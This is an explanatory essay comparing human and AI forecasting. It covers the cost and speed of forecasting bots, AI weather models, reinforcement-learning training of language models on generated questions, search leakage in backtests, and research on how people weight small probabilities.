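Low prices also make new kinds of forecast possible. Alexander discusses how to tell whether a party's victory would harm the economy when a weak economy may be why the party wins. One approach is to forecast every combination of the factors involved. Forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors would cost about $1,400 with the bot and over $5 million with the panel. At least one company does something similar, but Alexander notes there are no studies of how well it works.

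### Can speed make a forecast more accurate?

A machine that updates its forecast immediately can beat a more accurate person who updates late. Suppose a question is open for 90 days, and news on day 40 raises the true chance from 20% to 60%. Each day that a forecaster stays at 20% adds (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to her expected penalty. If she takes ten days to update but has exactly the right probability on the other 80 days, the delay adds 0.018 to her average daily penalty. If a machine updates immediately but is always ten percentage points off, its error adds only 0.010 to its average daily penalty.

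The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. Participants earn points based partly on how early they forecast, how many questions they cover and how often they update, so a bot's speed can help it finish above people who are more accurate on any given day.

Speed is also profitable on prediction markets, where a mispriced bet lasts only until someone corrects the price. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander's explanation is that plenty of people can beat these markets but need hours to find and analyse each bet, whereas an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because his system had already made the easy profits and rivals now had similar systems.

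The best evidence on whether frequent updating improves accuracy comes from human forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues followed 515 of them across 481 questions about world politics. The questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, but people made an average of only two forecasts on each. The researchers estimated that, other things being equal, an untrained person who made 1.1 forecasts per question would have a Brier score of 0.195, and one who made 2.8 would have a better score, 0.165. (These figures are half the published ones, which use Brier's original scale.) People who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.146, against 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent ones.

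Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's. Their advantage appeared only later, as one would expect if updating itself helps. But they also logged in more often, opened more news links and knew more about politics from the start, so updating may not explain all of their advantage.

People who made small revisions tended to have good first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Small revisions do not by themselves improve a forecast. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with each revision reduced by up to 30%, the final forecasts got worse, by up to 4%.

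The tournament also included an experiment in which about half of the participants, chosen at random, took an hour of training. The researchers report in Scientific American that the trained group then revised their forecasts in smaller, more frequent steps and were more accurate. The experiment shows that the training worked, but not that more frequent updating was the reason, because the researchers didn't assign people to update more or less often. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that frequency accounted for 17% of the benefit, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 35%, so its contribution may have been zero.

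Even if a second or third forecast on a question improves accuracy, an eightieth may not. Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, and among them the link between frequency and accuracy was weaker and not statistically significant. A bot that updates daily would make about 81 forecasts on a typical question from this tournament, and some of its daily changes would be noise. Developers could test whether the extra updates help by running the same bot on the same questions daily, weekly and monthly, which would be a much cleaner experiment than a tournament of volunteers can provide.

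### What weather agencies have measured

Weather agencies have measured the savings from AI more precisely, but they compare it with older computer models. Traditional models use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI model built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The model uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the next one, taking forty steps to produce a ten-day forecast.

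ECMWF (2025) gives figures for a later version, AIFS ENS, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. The figures for NOAA, the American weather agency, come from a CBS News report on the launch of the agency's AI models.

| AI model | What it produces | Speed | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS, 2024 version | 10-day forecast | 2.5 minutes | One graphics chip, where physics-based models need on the order of 1,000 processors |
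| AIFS ENS | 51 forecasts | Over 10 times faster than the physics-based system | About 1,000 times less energy |
| NOAA's AIGFS | 16-day forecast | About 40 minutes | 0.3% of the computing of the physics-based model |

Some of the saving at ECMWF comes from producing less detail. AIFS ENS uses grid points about 31 km apart, while the physics-based system uses points 9 km apart and so has roughly twelve times as many over the same area. AIFS ENS also needs the physics-based system to turn observations into a starting estimate of the atmosphere's state. ECMWF therefore runs the two side by side, and ECMWF (2026) announced upgrades to both on the same day in May.

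The figures for running a model also leave out training, as a NOAA official pointed out to CBS News. Training the 2024 version of AIFS took 64 chips about a week, or roughly 10,750 chip-hours. A ten-day forecast takes one chip two and a half minutes, so training used as much computing as about 258,000 forecasts. At four forecasts a day, that is more than 170 years' worth. The training computing per forecast falls as an agency makes more forecasts, for instance by running 51 at a time.

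None of these figures measures the cost of replacing a human forecaster, because meteorologists were not solving the equations by hand and they still interpret and correct the models' output.

### Costs missing from the price per forecast

AI forecasters have set-up costs too. Developers of top-ten bots in the autumn 2025 tournament reported spending between under 40 hours and more than four months of full-time work. Four months is about 700 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $70,000. That adds $700 to each forecast if the bot makes 100 of them, or 78 cents if it makes 90,000. Someone also has to write the questions precisely enough that everyone will later agree on the answers. AI agents can now do some of this work, and researchers used one such system to write 1,499 questions.

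Checking a bot's forecasts can cost more than producing them. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 90,000 forecasts, the job would take 7,500 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost $375,000, about three times the bot's bill. In practice people check only a sample, so some mistakes get through. Metaculus' *FutureEval* mentions a developer who lost roughly $500 in prize money to a single bug that affected a rare type of question. Another developer added an expensive model that used up the daily budget after about four questions. From then on the bot answered 50% to every question, without any warning.

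A mistake like that can affect thousands of forecasts before anyone notices. Different people often make different mistakes, which partly cancel in an average, but copies of the same machine tend to make the same ones. One developer in the spring 2026 tournament found that all the supposedly separate forecasters inside the bot had made the same silly assumption about how a question would be judged.

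The weather models have the same problem. Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the model predicts traces of rain or snow in dry regions where none falls, typically less than 0.1 mm in six hours. An error of 0.1 mm every six hours would add up to 12 mm in a month, which is serious for a desert. Averaging more runs of the model reduces its noise but leaves this bias in place.

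For many questions, the probability also changes too slowly for speed to matter. If the true chance moves from 20% to 22%, a ten-day delay in updating the forecast on a 90-day question adds less than 0.00005 to the average Brier score, compared with 0.018 in the earlier example. For a forecast about colds in 2040, getting an answer in five minutes instead of three weeks makes almost no difference to its accuracy. Daily updates are also of little use to people who can't act on them, such as a committee that meets once a quarter and will use only one of the 90 forecasts it has paid for.

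## Does more data make machine forecasts better?

A machine can learn from more past cases than an expert sees in a career, and it can also read more about the case it is predicting. A parole table has only the first advantage, since it draws on thousands of old files but uses only a couple of dozen facts about each new prisoner. A language model with a search engine may have both advantages.

### Practising on the past

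People can't easily practise forecasting on history because they already know what happened. Zou and colleagues give the example of judging, from the viewpoint of 1980, how likely the Soviet Union was to collapse. A language model's training data stops at some date, so developers can test it on later events whose outcomes are already known and grade its forecasts at once.

Autocast, which Zou and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt at this. It pairs 6,707 questions with more than 200 gigabytes of news, and models see no articles from after a question closed. The researchers trained models on questions from before mid-2021 and tested them on questions from the following year. On yes-or-no questions, a model that hadn't been trained on Autocast got 55% right. A model of the same size that had been trained on it got 60%, or the 65% mentioned earlier when it also read ten news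 articles per question. The human crowd got 92%. These models were tiny by today's standards, so their gap with the crowd is mainly of historical interest.

Tournament questions are a poor source of practice because people have to write them, so there are few of them. Most also have yes-or-no answers, so a model that reasons badly still earns a reward half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write questions with open-ended answers, in four steps.

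1. One model reads a news article and writes up to three questions that the article answers. A sample question asks who will be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025.
2. A second model discards questions that the article doesn't clearly settle, keeps the best one per article and rewrites any that give the answer away. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer itself. From 248,321 articles and about 745,000 draft questions, 52,183 questions survived this and some further filtering.
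3. The model in training answers each question several times, stating a probability each time that its answer is right.
4. A program scores the answers against what happened and adjusts the model so that answers like the higher-scoring ones become more likely. This is reinforcement learning.

The scoring rule in the last step took some care. If the model states probability q, the rewards are

right answer: 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]
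wrong answer: −q²

The terms with q in them are a version of the Brier score, and the extra 1 is a bonus for being right. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being correct. Without the bonus, giving that guess with 10% confidence scores 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. When Chandak and colleagues left out the bonus, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the bonus, the same guess scores 0.11 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The bonus doesn't depend on q, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence. Rewarding only correct answers made the stated probabilities worse than useless.

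The researchers tested the trained model on 302 questions about May to August 2025, taken from different news outlets. The model had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), yet its probabilities scored better than those of an OpenAI model with 120 billion. The same training raised another small model's accuracy by 25 percentage points, and that model kept improving as the researchers added questions.

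The quality of the training questions mattered more than their number, though. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the wording. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 filtered only for leaked answers. The type of question also mattered. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers added 2,000 of those to the final training set.

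### From search to probability

However much training a model has had, it must search for information about last week's events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system that searches in up to ten steps. At each step, a language model updates a short written summary containing its current probability, its confidence, the evidence on each side and the open questions. It then chooses its next action, such as running a search, opening a page, looking up a data series or submitting its forecast.

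One test question concerned Donald Trump's order of January 2025 to rename the Gulf of Mexico. Would the website WorldAtlas.com display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July? One of the system's five runs went like this:

| Step | Action and evidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No information yet | 50% |
| 1 | Searches for the two names; notes that attempts to rename places usually fail | 5% |
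| 2 | Opens a WorldAtlas page; notes the order and that Google Maps has changed its label | 65% |
| 3–9 | Runs more searches, mostly inconclusive; finds that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images | 65% |
| 10 | Reasons that such sites take one to three years to update, and submits | 28% |

The website did not display the new name in time. The other four runs missed the point about fixed images and averaged about 64%. The average of all five was 57%, for a Brier score of 0.32, which is worse than answering 50%. The run in the table scored 0.08. In that run, the model made its last and most important change without finding anything new. It already had the relevant facts but only put them together when it had to commit to an answer.

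Keeping the written summary raised the Brier Index (higher is better) from 70.2 to 73.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 points for a smaller Gemini model. It made no clear difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

Murphy also tested whether a formula could combine the evidence better than the model did. Bayes' rule gives the textbook method:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if the answer is yes ÷ chance of seeing it if the answer is no)

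If an article is three times as likely to appear when the answer is yes as when it is no, even odds become three to one, or 75%. In Murphy's test, a language model rated how typical each search result would be in each case, and a version of this calculation combined the ratings. On 80 questions, the best version reached an index of 65.7. Ignoring the evidence gave 63.1, and letting the model judge the same evidence as a whole gave 70.4.

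This reverses the pattern in Dawes's studies, where simple sums predicted better than the experts. News articles often repeat one another, so a formula that treats each one as new evidence counts the same fact many times. Murphy reduced the weight of every article to allow for this, and chose the reduction that worked best on these same questions, but the formula still lost.

### How much does searching help?

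Some early studies, including the one that introduced ForecastBench, found that giving a language model a search tool did not improve its forecasts. Stadie and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the searches were poor. On ForecastBench questions, their model had a Brier score of 0.123 without search (lower is better). It scored 0.122 when it wrote three queries in advance and used the weaker of two search services. It scored 0.114 with the better service and agentic search, in which the model chooses each query based on earlier results.

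The second explanation is that many tests showed the model a market price, which already reflects much of the news. These are the scores on questions from prediction markets:

| | Without market price | With market price |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agentic search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. A model that saw the price but couldn't search did worse than the price alone, while a model that could search did better.

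These were backtests, though, and search is one of the main ways answers leak into them. Stadie and colleagues describe asking a model, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. A search for "Google stock price analysis" may return a page stating that it did, even if the search service is told to exclude anything published after July. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained later information. Small rates like this add up over a long search. In an audit of Murphy's system, a second model flagged only 1.5% of the results that had passed the filters, but 14 of the 76 questions that used web search had at least one flagged result.

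Leaks probably can't explain the whole benefit. To lower the score from 0.116 to 0.085 on their own, they would have to reveal the answers to about 27% of the questions, assuming those questions were of average difficulty.

Some leaks of later information are harder to count. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6", some of the pages may have been old, but today's search engine probably returned them because of what happened later. Backtests of formulas have a similar problem with revised data. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original figures, so a backtest of a stock-picking formula for 2000 may use numbers that no investor had at the time.

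Paleka and colleagues also warn that even without leaks, a model's score may not reflect its accuracy on other subjects, because forecasting platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters enjoy. To prevent leaks, they suggest asking only questions that could be settled by the test date whatever the answer, and having models search a fixed archive of dated pages.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) provide the best evidence that reading helps. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, they built such an archive from about 20 million news pages that a crawler had saved before 1 July 2026, and asked eight recent models 287 questions as of that date. Searching the archive and a screened version of the web raised the average Brier Index from 53.0 to 56.4, and every model improved. The archive alone, which cannot contain later news, produced about four fifths of the gain.

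Models that read more pages per question tended to gain more from search, with a correlation of 0.83. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points, while Kimi K3 read far more and gained 5.8. With only eight models, some other difference between them could explain the correlation. Limiting one model to different numbers of pages would be a better test.

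Search also made some forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues counted a question as a failure if the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Search turned 41 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, and 76 questions remained failures either way. In one case, every published forecast overestimated a film's opening weekend, so reading more of them could not help. In another, models applied the production timetable of one coin to a different coin. Search helped little or hurt on geopolitics, perhaps because the models found mostly commentary and rival predictions.

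### Old training data

Search can only partly make up for a model's outdated training data. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a test that generates questions from each day's news. Across 31,510 questions about events from 2020 to 2024, models' average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end. On questions with four options, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%.

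Some of this decline is unsurprising, because a model's training data may include the outcomes of events from before its training ended. GPT-4's accuracy on four-option questions fell by about 4% a year before that point and 19% a year after it. But the decline continued when models could read recent articles, and most models declined slightly even when they had the article that contained the answer. Dai and colleagues think the models' outdated knowledge made them worse at interpreting new articles. The old Illinois parole table had a simpler version of this problem, because it kept predicting violation rates that no longer applied.

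Daily Oracle's questions are poor examples of forecasting, though. Paleka and colleagues found that even simple classifiers could get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts. They also estimate that more than 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill. The decline in accuracy when models are given text containing the answer is more informative, since it measures how well they read.

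### Predicting the results of experiments

No researcher can keep up with the scientific literature, so predicting scientific results should suit a machine that reads a lot. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this with BrainBench in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Each of BrainBench's 200 main test cases pairs the summary of a recent neuroscience paper with a copy in which an expert has changed the result. The task is to pick the real one. The language models did this by calculating which version was less surprising as text. They averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 66.2% for the people with the most expertise on each case.

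The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the altered results, so they must have been using the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. How difficult a case was for the models correlated only weakly with how difficult it was for people (0.15), which suggests that combining model and human predictions could work well.

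*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. The models may therefore not have been reasoning about the brain as a scientist would. Pattern learning may be enough for forecasting, provided the next experiment follows the old patterns.

A newer test, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. It uses 405 tasks from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, and many require a number or a written prediction instead of a choice between options. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. The best models, from late 2025, did slightly better than the experts, but neither group was accurate enough to replace an experiment.

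The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time on results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the result. A laboratory could use the experts' confident predictions, but not the models', to skip some experiments. On BrainBench, confidence had tracked accuracy for both groups, but there the researchers calculated the models' confidence from how surprising the texts were instead of asking the models to state it.

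Extra information helped in *SciPredict* when it was well chosen. Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but notes that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

### When thousands of variables hardly help

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers tried to predict how American children's lives would turn out. The organisers supplied survey data on more than 4,200 families from a child's birth to age nine. Entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and layoffs. The measure was

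R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ mean squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best of 160 models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. An R² of 0.19 means that the typical error is only 10% smaller than when predicting the average. By the same measure, Burgess's parole score reached 0.23 with 21 factors, although he had tested it on the men he used to build it.

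*Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2018) describes an entry that used more than 12,000 variables and won three of the six contests. Yet the best entries only modestly outperformed a formula with four variables that an expert in the field had chosen, according to *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026).

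Cantrell and colleagues checked whether the Challenge had happened to pick six unusually difficult outcomes. They used over 15,000 variables from the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the elaborate procedure typically did little better than a very simple one.

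One problem is that the survey has far more variables than families. Among 15,000 variables with no connection to an outcome, about 750 would pass the usual one-in-twenty test of statistical significance by chance. Cantrell and colleagues limited each model to at most 50 variables and removed very rare characteristics, which produced false patterns. Data on more families would help separate real patterns from chance ones.

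The other problem is that the variables may only weakly predict what happens next, and adding more families would not fix that. Suppose 20% of parents lose their jobs, and a perfect analysis of the survey divides all the parents into two equal groups with risks of 15% and 25%. The second group's risk is two thirds higher, which might matter a great deal to a policymaker. But compared with predicting 20% for everyone, the Brier score improves only from 0.16 to 0.1575, an R² of less than 0.02. Data on a million more families would make the estimates of the two risks more precise, but would not move the risks themselves closer to 0% or 100%.

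*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists several possible explanations for the Challenge's poor results: the sample may have been too small, researchers may understand child development less well than they thought, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable. The Challenge's results can't show which explanation is right. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points to the six years between the last survey data and the outcomes. In that time a child can change schools, fall ill or meet an inspiring teacher, and none of this would appear in data recorded at age nine.

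An expert with the same survey would face the same limit, so low predictability does not favour human judgment. A teacher who knew the child at 14 might do better, but so might a model with data from that year. Without such data, the best forecast for most children stays close to the average, and a four-variable formula achieves most of its accuracy at a fraction of the cost of collecting thousands of variables.

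## Do people overweight small probabilities?

The fourth claim for machine forecasts is that people give unlikely events more weight than their chances warrant, for example by treating a 1% chance as if it were 5%. Good data won't correct this error. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people choose between gambles. These experiments show that people overweight small chances when they act on a probability, but a forecast depends on which probability they believe.

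### What gambles reveal

Suppose someone values a 1% chance of winning $200 at $10, although the gamble pays only $2 on average. Dividing the $10 by the $200 prize gives a decision weight of 5%, which means the 1% chance counts for as much in this person's choice as a 5% chance should.

The same arithmetic works for insurance. Someone who would pay $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400 is paying more than three times the average loss of $4, which gives the 1% chance a decision weight of 3.5%. Overweighting small chances would explain why people buy both lottery tickets, which looks reckless, and insurance, which looks cautious.

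Both figures are median answers from an experiment in the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They showed 25 graduate students with no special training in decision theory 56 gambles, half with gains and half with losses. For each gamble, a computer displayed the odds, the average payoff and seven guaranteed amounts of money. The student chose between the gamble and each amount, then did the same with seven more amounts to narrow the range. The gamble's cash value was the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest they rejected.

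Four of the gambles involved a 1% chance:

| Gamble | Average result | Median cash value | Weight of the 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of winning $200 | +$2 | +$10 | 5% |
| 1% chance of winning $400 | +$4 | +$12 | 3% |
| 1% chance of losing $200 | −$2 | −$3 | 1.5% |
| 1% chance of losing $400 | −$4 | −$14 | 3.5% |

All four weights are above 1%, but they vary a lot. They also depend on the assumption that $200 matters exactly twenty times as much as $10. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the value of money grows a little more slowly than the amount, which would raise the first weight to about 7%.

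The pattern reversed at high probabilities. The students valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at only $78, as if they were underweighting the likely outcome. Of the 25 students, 22 usually took risks when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and avoided them when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely.

The students received a flat $25, so they lost nothing by answering carelessly. But Tversky and Kahneman also cite an experiment in Beijing with much higher stakes, in which students earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Those students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its average payoff, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the effect. The experiment may exaggerate it, though, because the students named the prices at which they would sell the gamble, and selling prices tend to be high.

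### The weighting curve

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky first published in 1979, describes how people choose between risks. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). The 1992 version uses this formula:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If g is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values raise the weights of small probabilities and lower those of large ones. The students' median g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

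For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01 to the power 0.61 is 0.060 and 0.99 to the same power is 0.994. Their sum, 1.054, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.090. Dividing 0.060 by 1.090 gives a weight of about 5.5%. Other probabilities work the same way:

| Stated chance | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for gains | 5.5% | 13% | 19% | 42% | 71% | 91% |
| Weight for losses | 4% | 11% | 17% | 45% | 77% | 95% |

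The curve is steepest at its ends. For gains, going from 0% to 1% adds 5.5 points of weight, and going from 99% to 100% adds 9. Between 10% and 90%, each percentage point adds about 0.7 points on average.

Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the formula's fit only between 5% and 95%, so the weights for 1% and 99% are extrapolations. They warn that people may greatly overweight a very small chance or ignore it.

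Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different formula from assumptions about people's preferences:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a)

In Prelec's formula, a lies between 0 and 1, and a probability of about 37% has a weight equal to itself whatever the value of a. With a set to 0.65, one of the values Prelec plots, a 5% chance has a weight of 13%, the same as in the 1992 formula. But for a one-in-a-million chance, the 1992 formula gives a weight of 0.02% and Prelec's gives 0.4%, about 18 times as much. Prelec wanted to capture the feeling that two chances in a million are hardly different from one, and in his formula the second chance raises the weight by only 20%. We can't tell from choices between ordinary gambles which formula is right at that scale, so neither is a reliable guide to how people treat the risk of a rare catastrophe.

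The curve also describes a typical person, and individuals differ. One of the 25 students did roughly the opposite of the rest, avoiding unlikely gains and gambling on unlikely losses. In 1999, Richard Gonzalez and George Wu drew a separate curve for each of ten people and found that the curves differed greatly in height and in how sharply they bent. Correcting everyone's judgements with g = 0.61 would therefore make some people's worse.

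### A decision weight is not a belief

The computer in the 1992 experiment displayed the odds, so a student who valued the lottery at $10 still knew that the chance of winning was 1%. People may overpay for a lottery ticket because they enjoy hoping, or for insurance because they dislike worrying, without being wrong about the odds.

Unlike probabilities, decision weights don't add up to 100%. A 50% chance of a gain has a weight of 42%, so the weights of heads and tails in a coin toss add up to 84%. A weather forecaster who reported decision weights could give a 42% chance of rain and a 42% chance of no rain.

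The weighting curve therefore doesn't show that people make biased forecasts. Someone who overpays for lottery tickets can still correctly put the chance of winning at 1%, and no machine could then achieve a better expected Brier score. Overweighting may matter more in how people respond to forecasts than in how they make them. If a mayor reacts to a 1% chance of flooding as if it were 5%, replacing the meteorologist with a machine that gives the same forecast won't change the reaction.

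Even if a forecaster did report decision weights, overweighting unlikely events would worsen their expected Brier score only slightly. Saying 5.5% when the true chance is 1% adds only 0.002. Underweighting likely events would worsen it far more. Saying 71% when the true chance is 90% adds 0.036, about 18 times as much.

### How well do people judge causes of death?

Testing people's beliefs requires asking for them directly. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 74 people, whom they recruited through a student newspaper, to estimate how many Americans died each year from 40 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the averages (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers):

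| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, group told about car accidents | Estimate, group told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated the rarest causes of death and underestimated the common ones. Heart disease killed about 360,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's estimates implied a ratio of only 68. People still had a reasonable idea of the order of the causes. The average estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true figures on a logarithmic scale.

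This pattern resembles the weighting curve, but the change from too high to too low comes at a much lower probability. The first group's estimates changed at around 800 deaths a year, or four in a million people. In choices between gambles, people change from overweighting to underweighting at a probability of roughly one in three. Every cause on the list was a small risk, since even all diseases together killed less than 1% of Americans in a year. If people overestimated small probabilities in general, they would have overestimated all of these causes, but they underestimated the annual risk of dying from heart disease, which was about 0.4%.

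People's estimates are better described as compressing a huge range of frequencies into a smaller one. How high the estimates were overall depended partly on the number the researchers gave as a hint. The group given the larger number gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, including the two used as hints. The group given the smaller number switched from overestimating to underestimating at only about 250 deaths a year. A forecaster who compresses frequencies this way could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk and underestimate a one-in-a-thousand risk, even though both are small.

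Lichtenstein and colleagues also concluded, more famously, that people overestimated dramatic causes of death such as homicide and tornadoes, compared with other causes that were about as common, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Newspaper coverage had a similar slant, so many later authors blamed the news for people's errors.

That finding has not held up well. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original data with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic deaths in all three, but people's estimates showed the same slant only in the 1978 data. Together, the studies favoured, by odds of about seven to one, the view that people do not judge dramatic and undramatic causes differently. People's estimates were more closely related to how many deaths of each kind they could recall among people they knew.

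Pachur compared how people ranked the causes, not the numbers they gave. Compressing a scale doesn't change the ranking, so his results don't contradict the compression in the original estimates.

### Learning the odds from experience

In real life, people often learn how likely something is by watching what happens. A parent deciding on a vaccine may read that it causes seizures in about one child in 14,000, but a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has probably never seen a case, since the chance of seeing none is about 93%. The two may then treat the same risk very differently.

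Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested this in 2004 with 100 students in Israel. Half of them read descriptions of pairs of gambles. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid. When they felt ready, they chose one gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point. Each student answered three of the six problems. These are four of the results:

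| Riskier gamble | Alternative | Chose the riskier gamble after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | 3 points for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 points | 25% chance of winning 3 points | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Losing 3 points for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | 3 points for certain | 36% | 88% |

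People who had sampled the gambles acted as if rare events were less likely than they were. They passed up small chances of a prize and accepted small chances of a large loss. In the last row, they also seemed to underweight the rarer event, a 20% chance of winning nothing.

They stopped sampling early, which explains much of this result. The median was only 15 presses per problem, or about seven for each button. If a button gives points 10% of the time, someone who presses it seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing any. In the first problem above, 18 of the 25 students never saw the 32 points. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event at a rate below its true probability.

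Small samples lead more people to underestimate a rare event than to overestimate it, even though they don't bias the average estimate. Suppose 1,000 people each sample a 10% event 20 times. They will see it twice on average, but about 392 will see it once or never, while only about 323 will see it three times or more. If they all reported the frequency they had seen, the crowd's average would be close to 10%, although nearly two fifths of its members would say 5% or less.

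Students also relied more on what they had seen most recently. The average payoffs from the second half of their samples correctly predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Rare events are less likely to be among the last few things people have seen, so this habit would lead people to neglect them even after long observation.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap is sampling error. A student who never saw the prize may have weighed the evidence correctly and been unlucky. Prospect theory would be wrong about such choices only if people underweighted rare events that they had seen as often as the true probabilities imply.

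The students' choices suggest that sampling error explains most of the gap. In the three of six problems that offered a rare prize, students who had seen the prize less often than expected chose the gamble with the prize only 14% of the time (8 of 56 choices). Those who had seen it at least as often as expected chose that gamble 58% of the time (11 of 19), about the same as the 59% among students who had read the odds. But nineteen choices are too few to settle the matter, and some of those students had seen the prize more often than expected.

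Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error does not fully explain why people underweight rare events when they decide from experience. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues, covering more than 70,000 choices, found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on descriptions. Some of the gap remained even when sampling error was almost absent.

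Human forecasters may not all misjudge rare risks in the same direction. People who read about a rare risk may overreact to it, while experts who rely on their own experience may dismiss it because they have never seen it happen. A machine with access to thousands of past cases could help correct both errors, by lowering the readers' estimates and raising the experts'.

### Why small chances might seem larger

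Tversky and Kahneman explained the weighting curve by diminishing sensitivity, the tendency to notice a change less the further it is from a reference point. For probability, the natural reference points are impossibility and certainty. A rise from 0% to 10% feels larger than a rise from 30% to 40% because it makes an impossible event possible. This explanation predicts that the curve is steep near 0% and 100% but not distorted at 0% or 100% themselves, since people should recognise an impossible event as impossible. It describes the shape of the curve well but does not explain why people are less sensitive in the middle.

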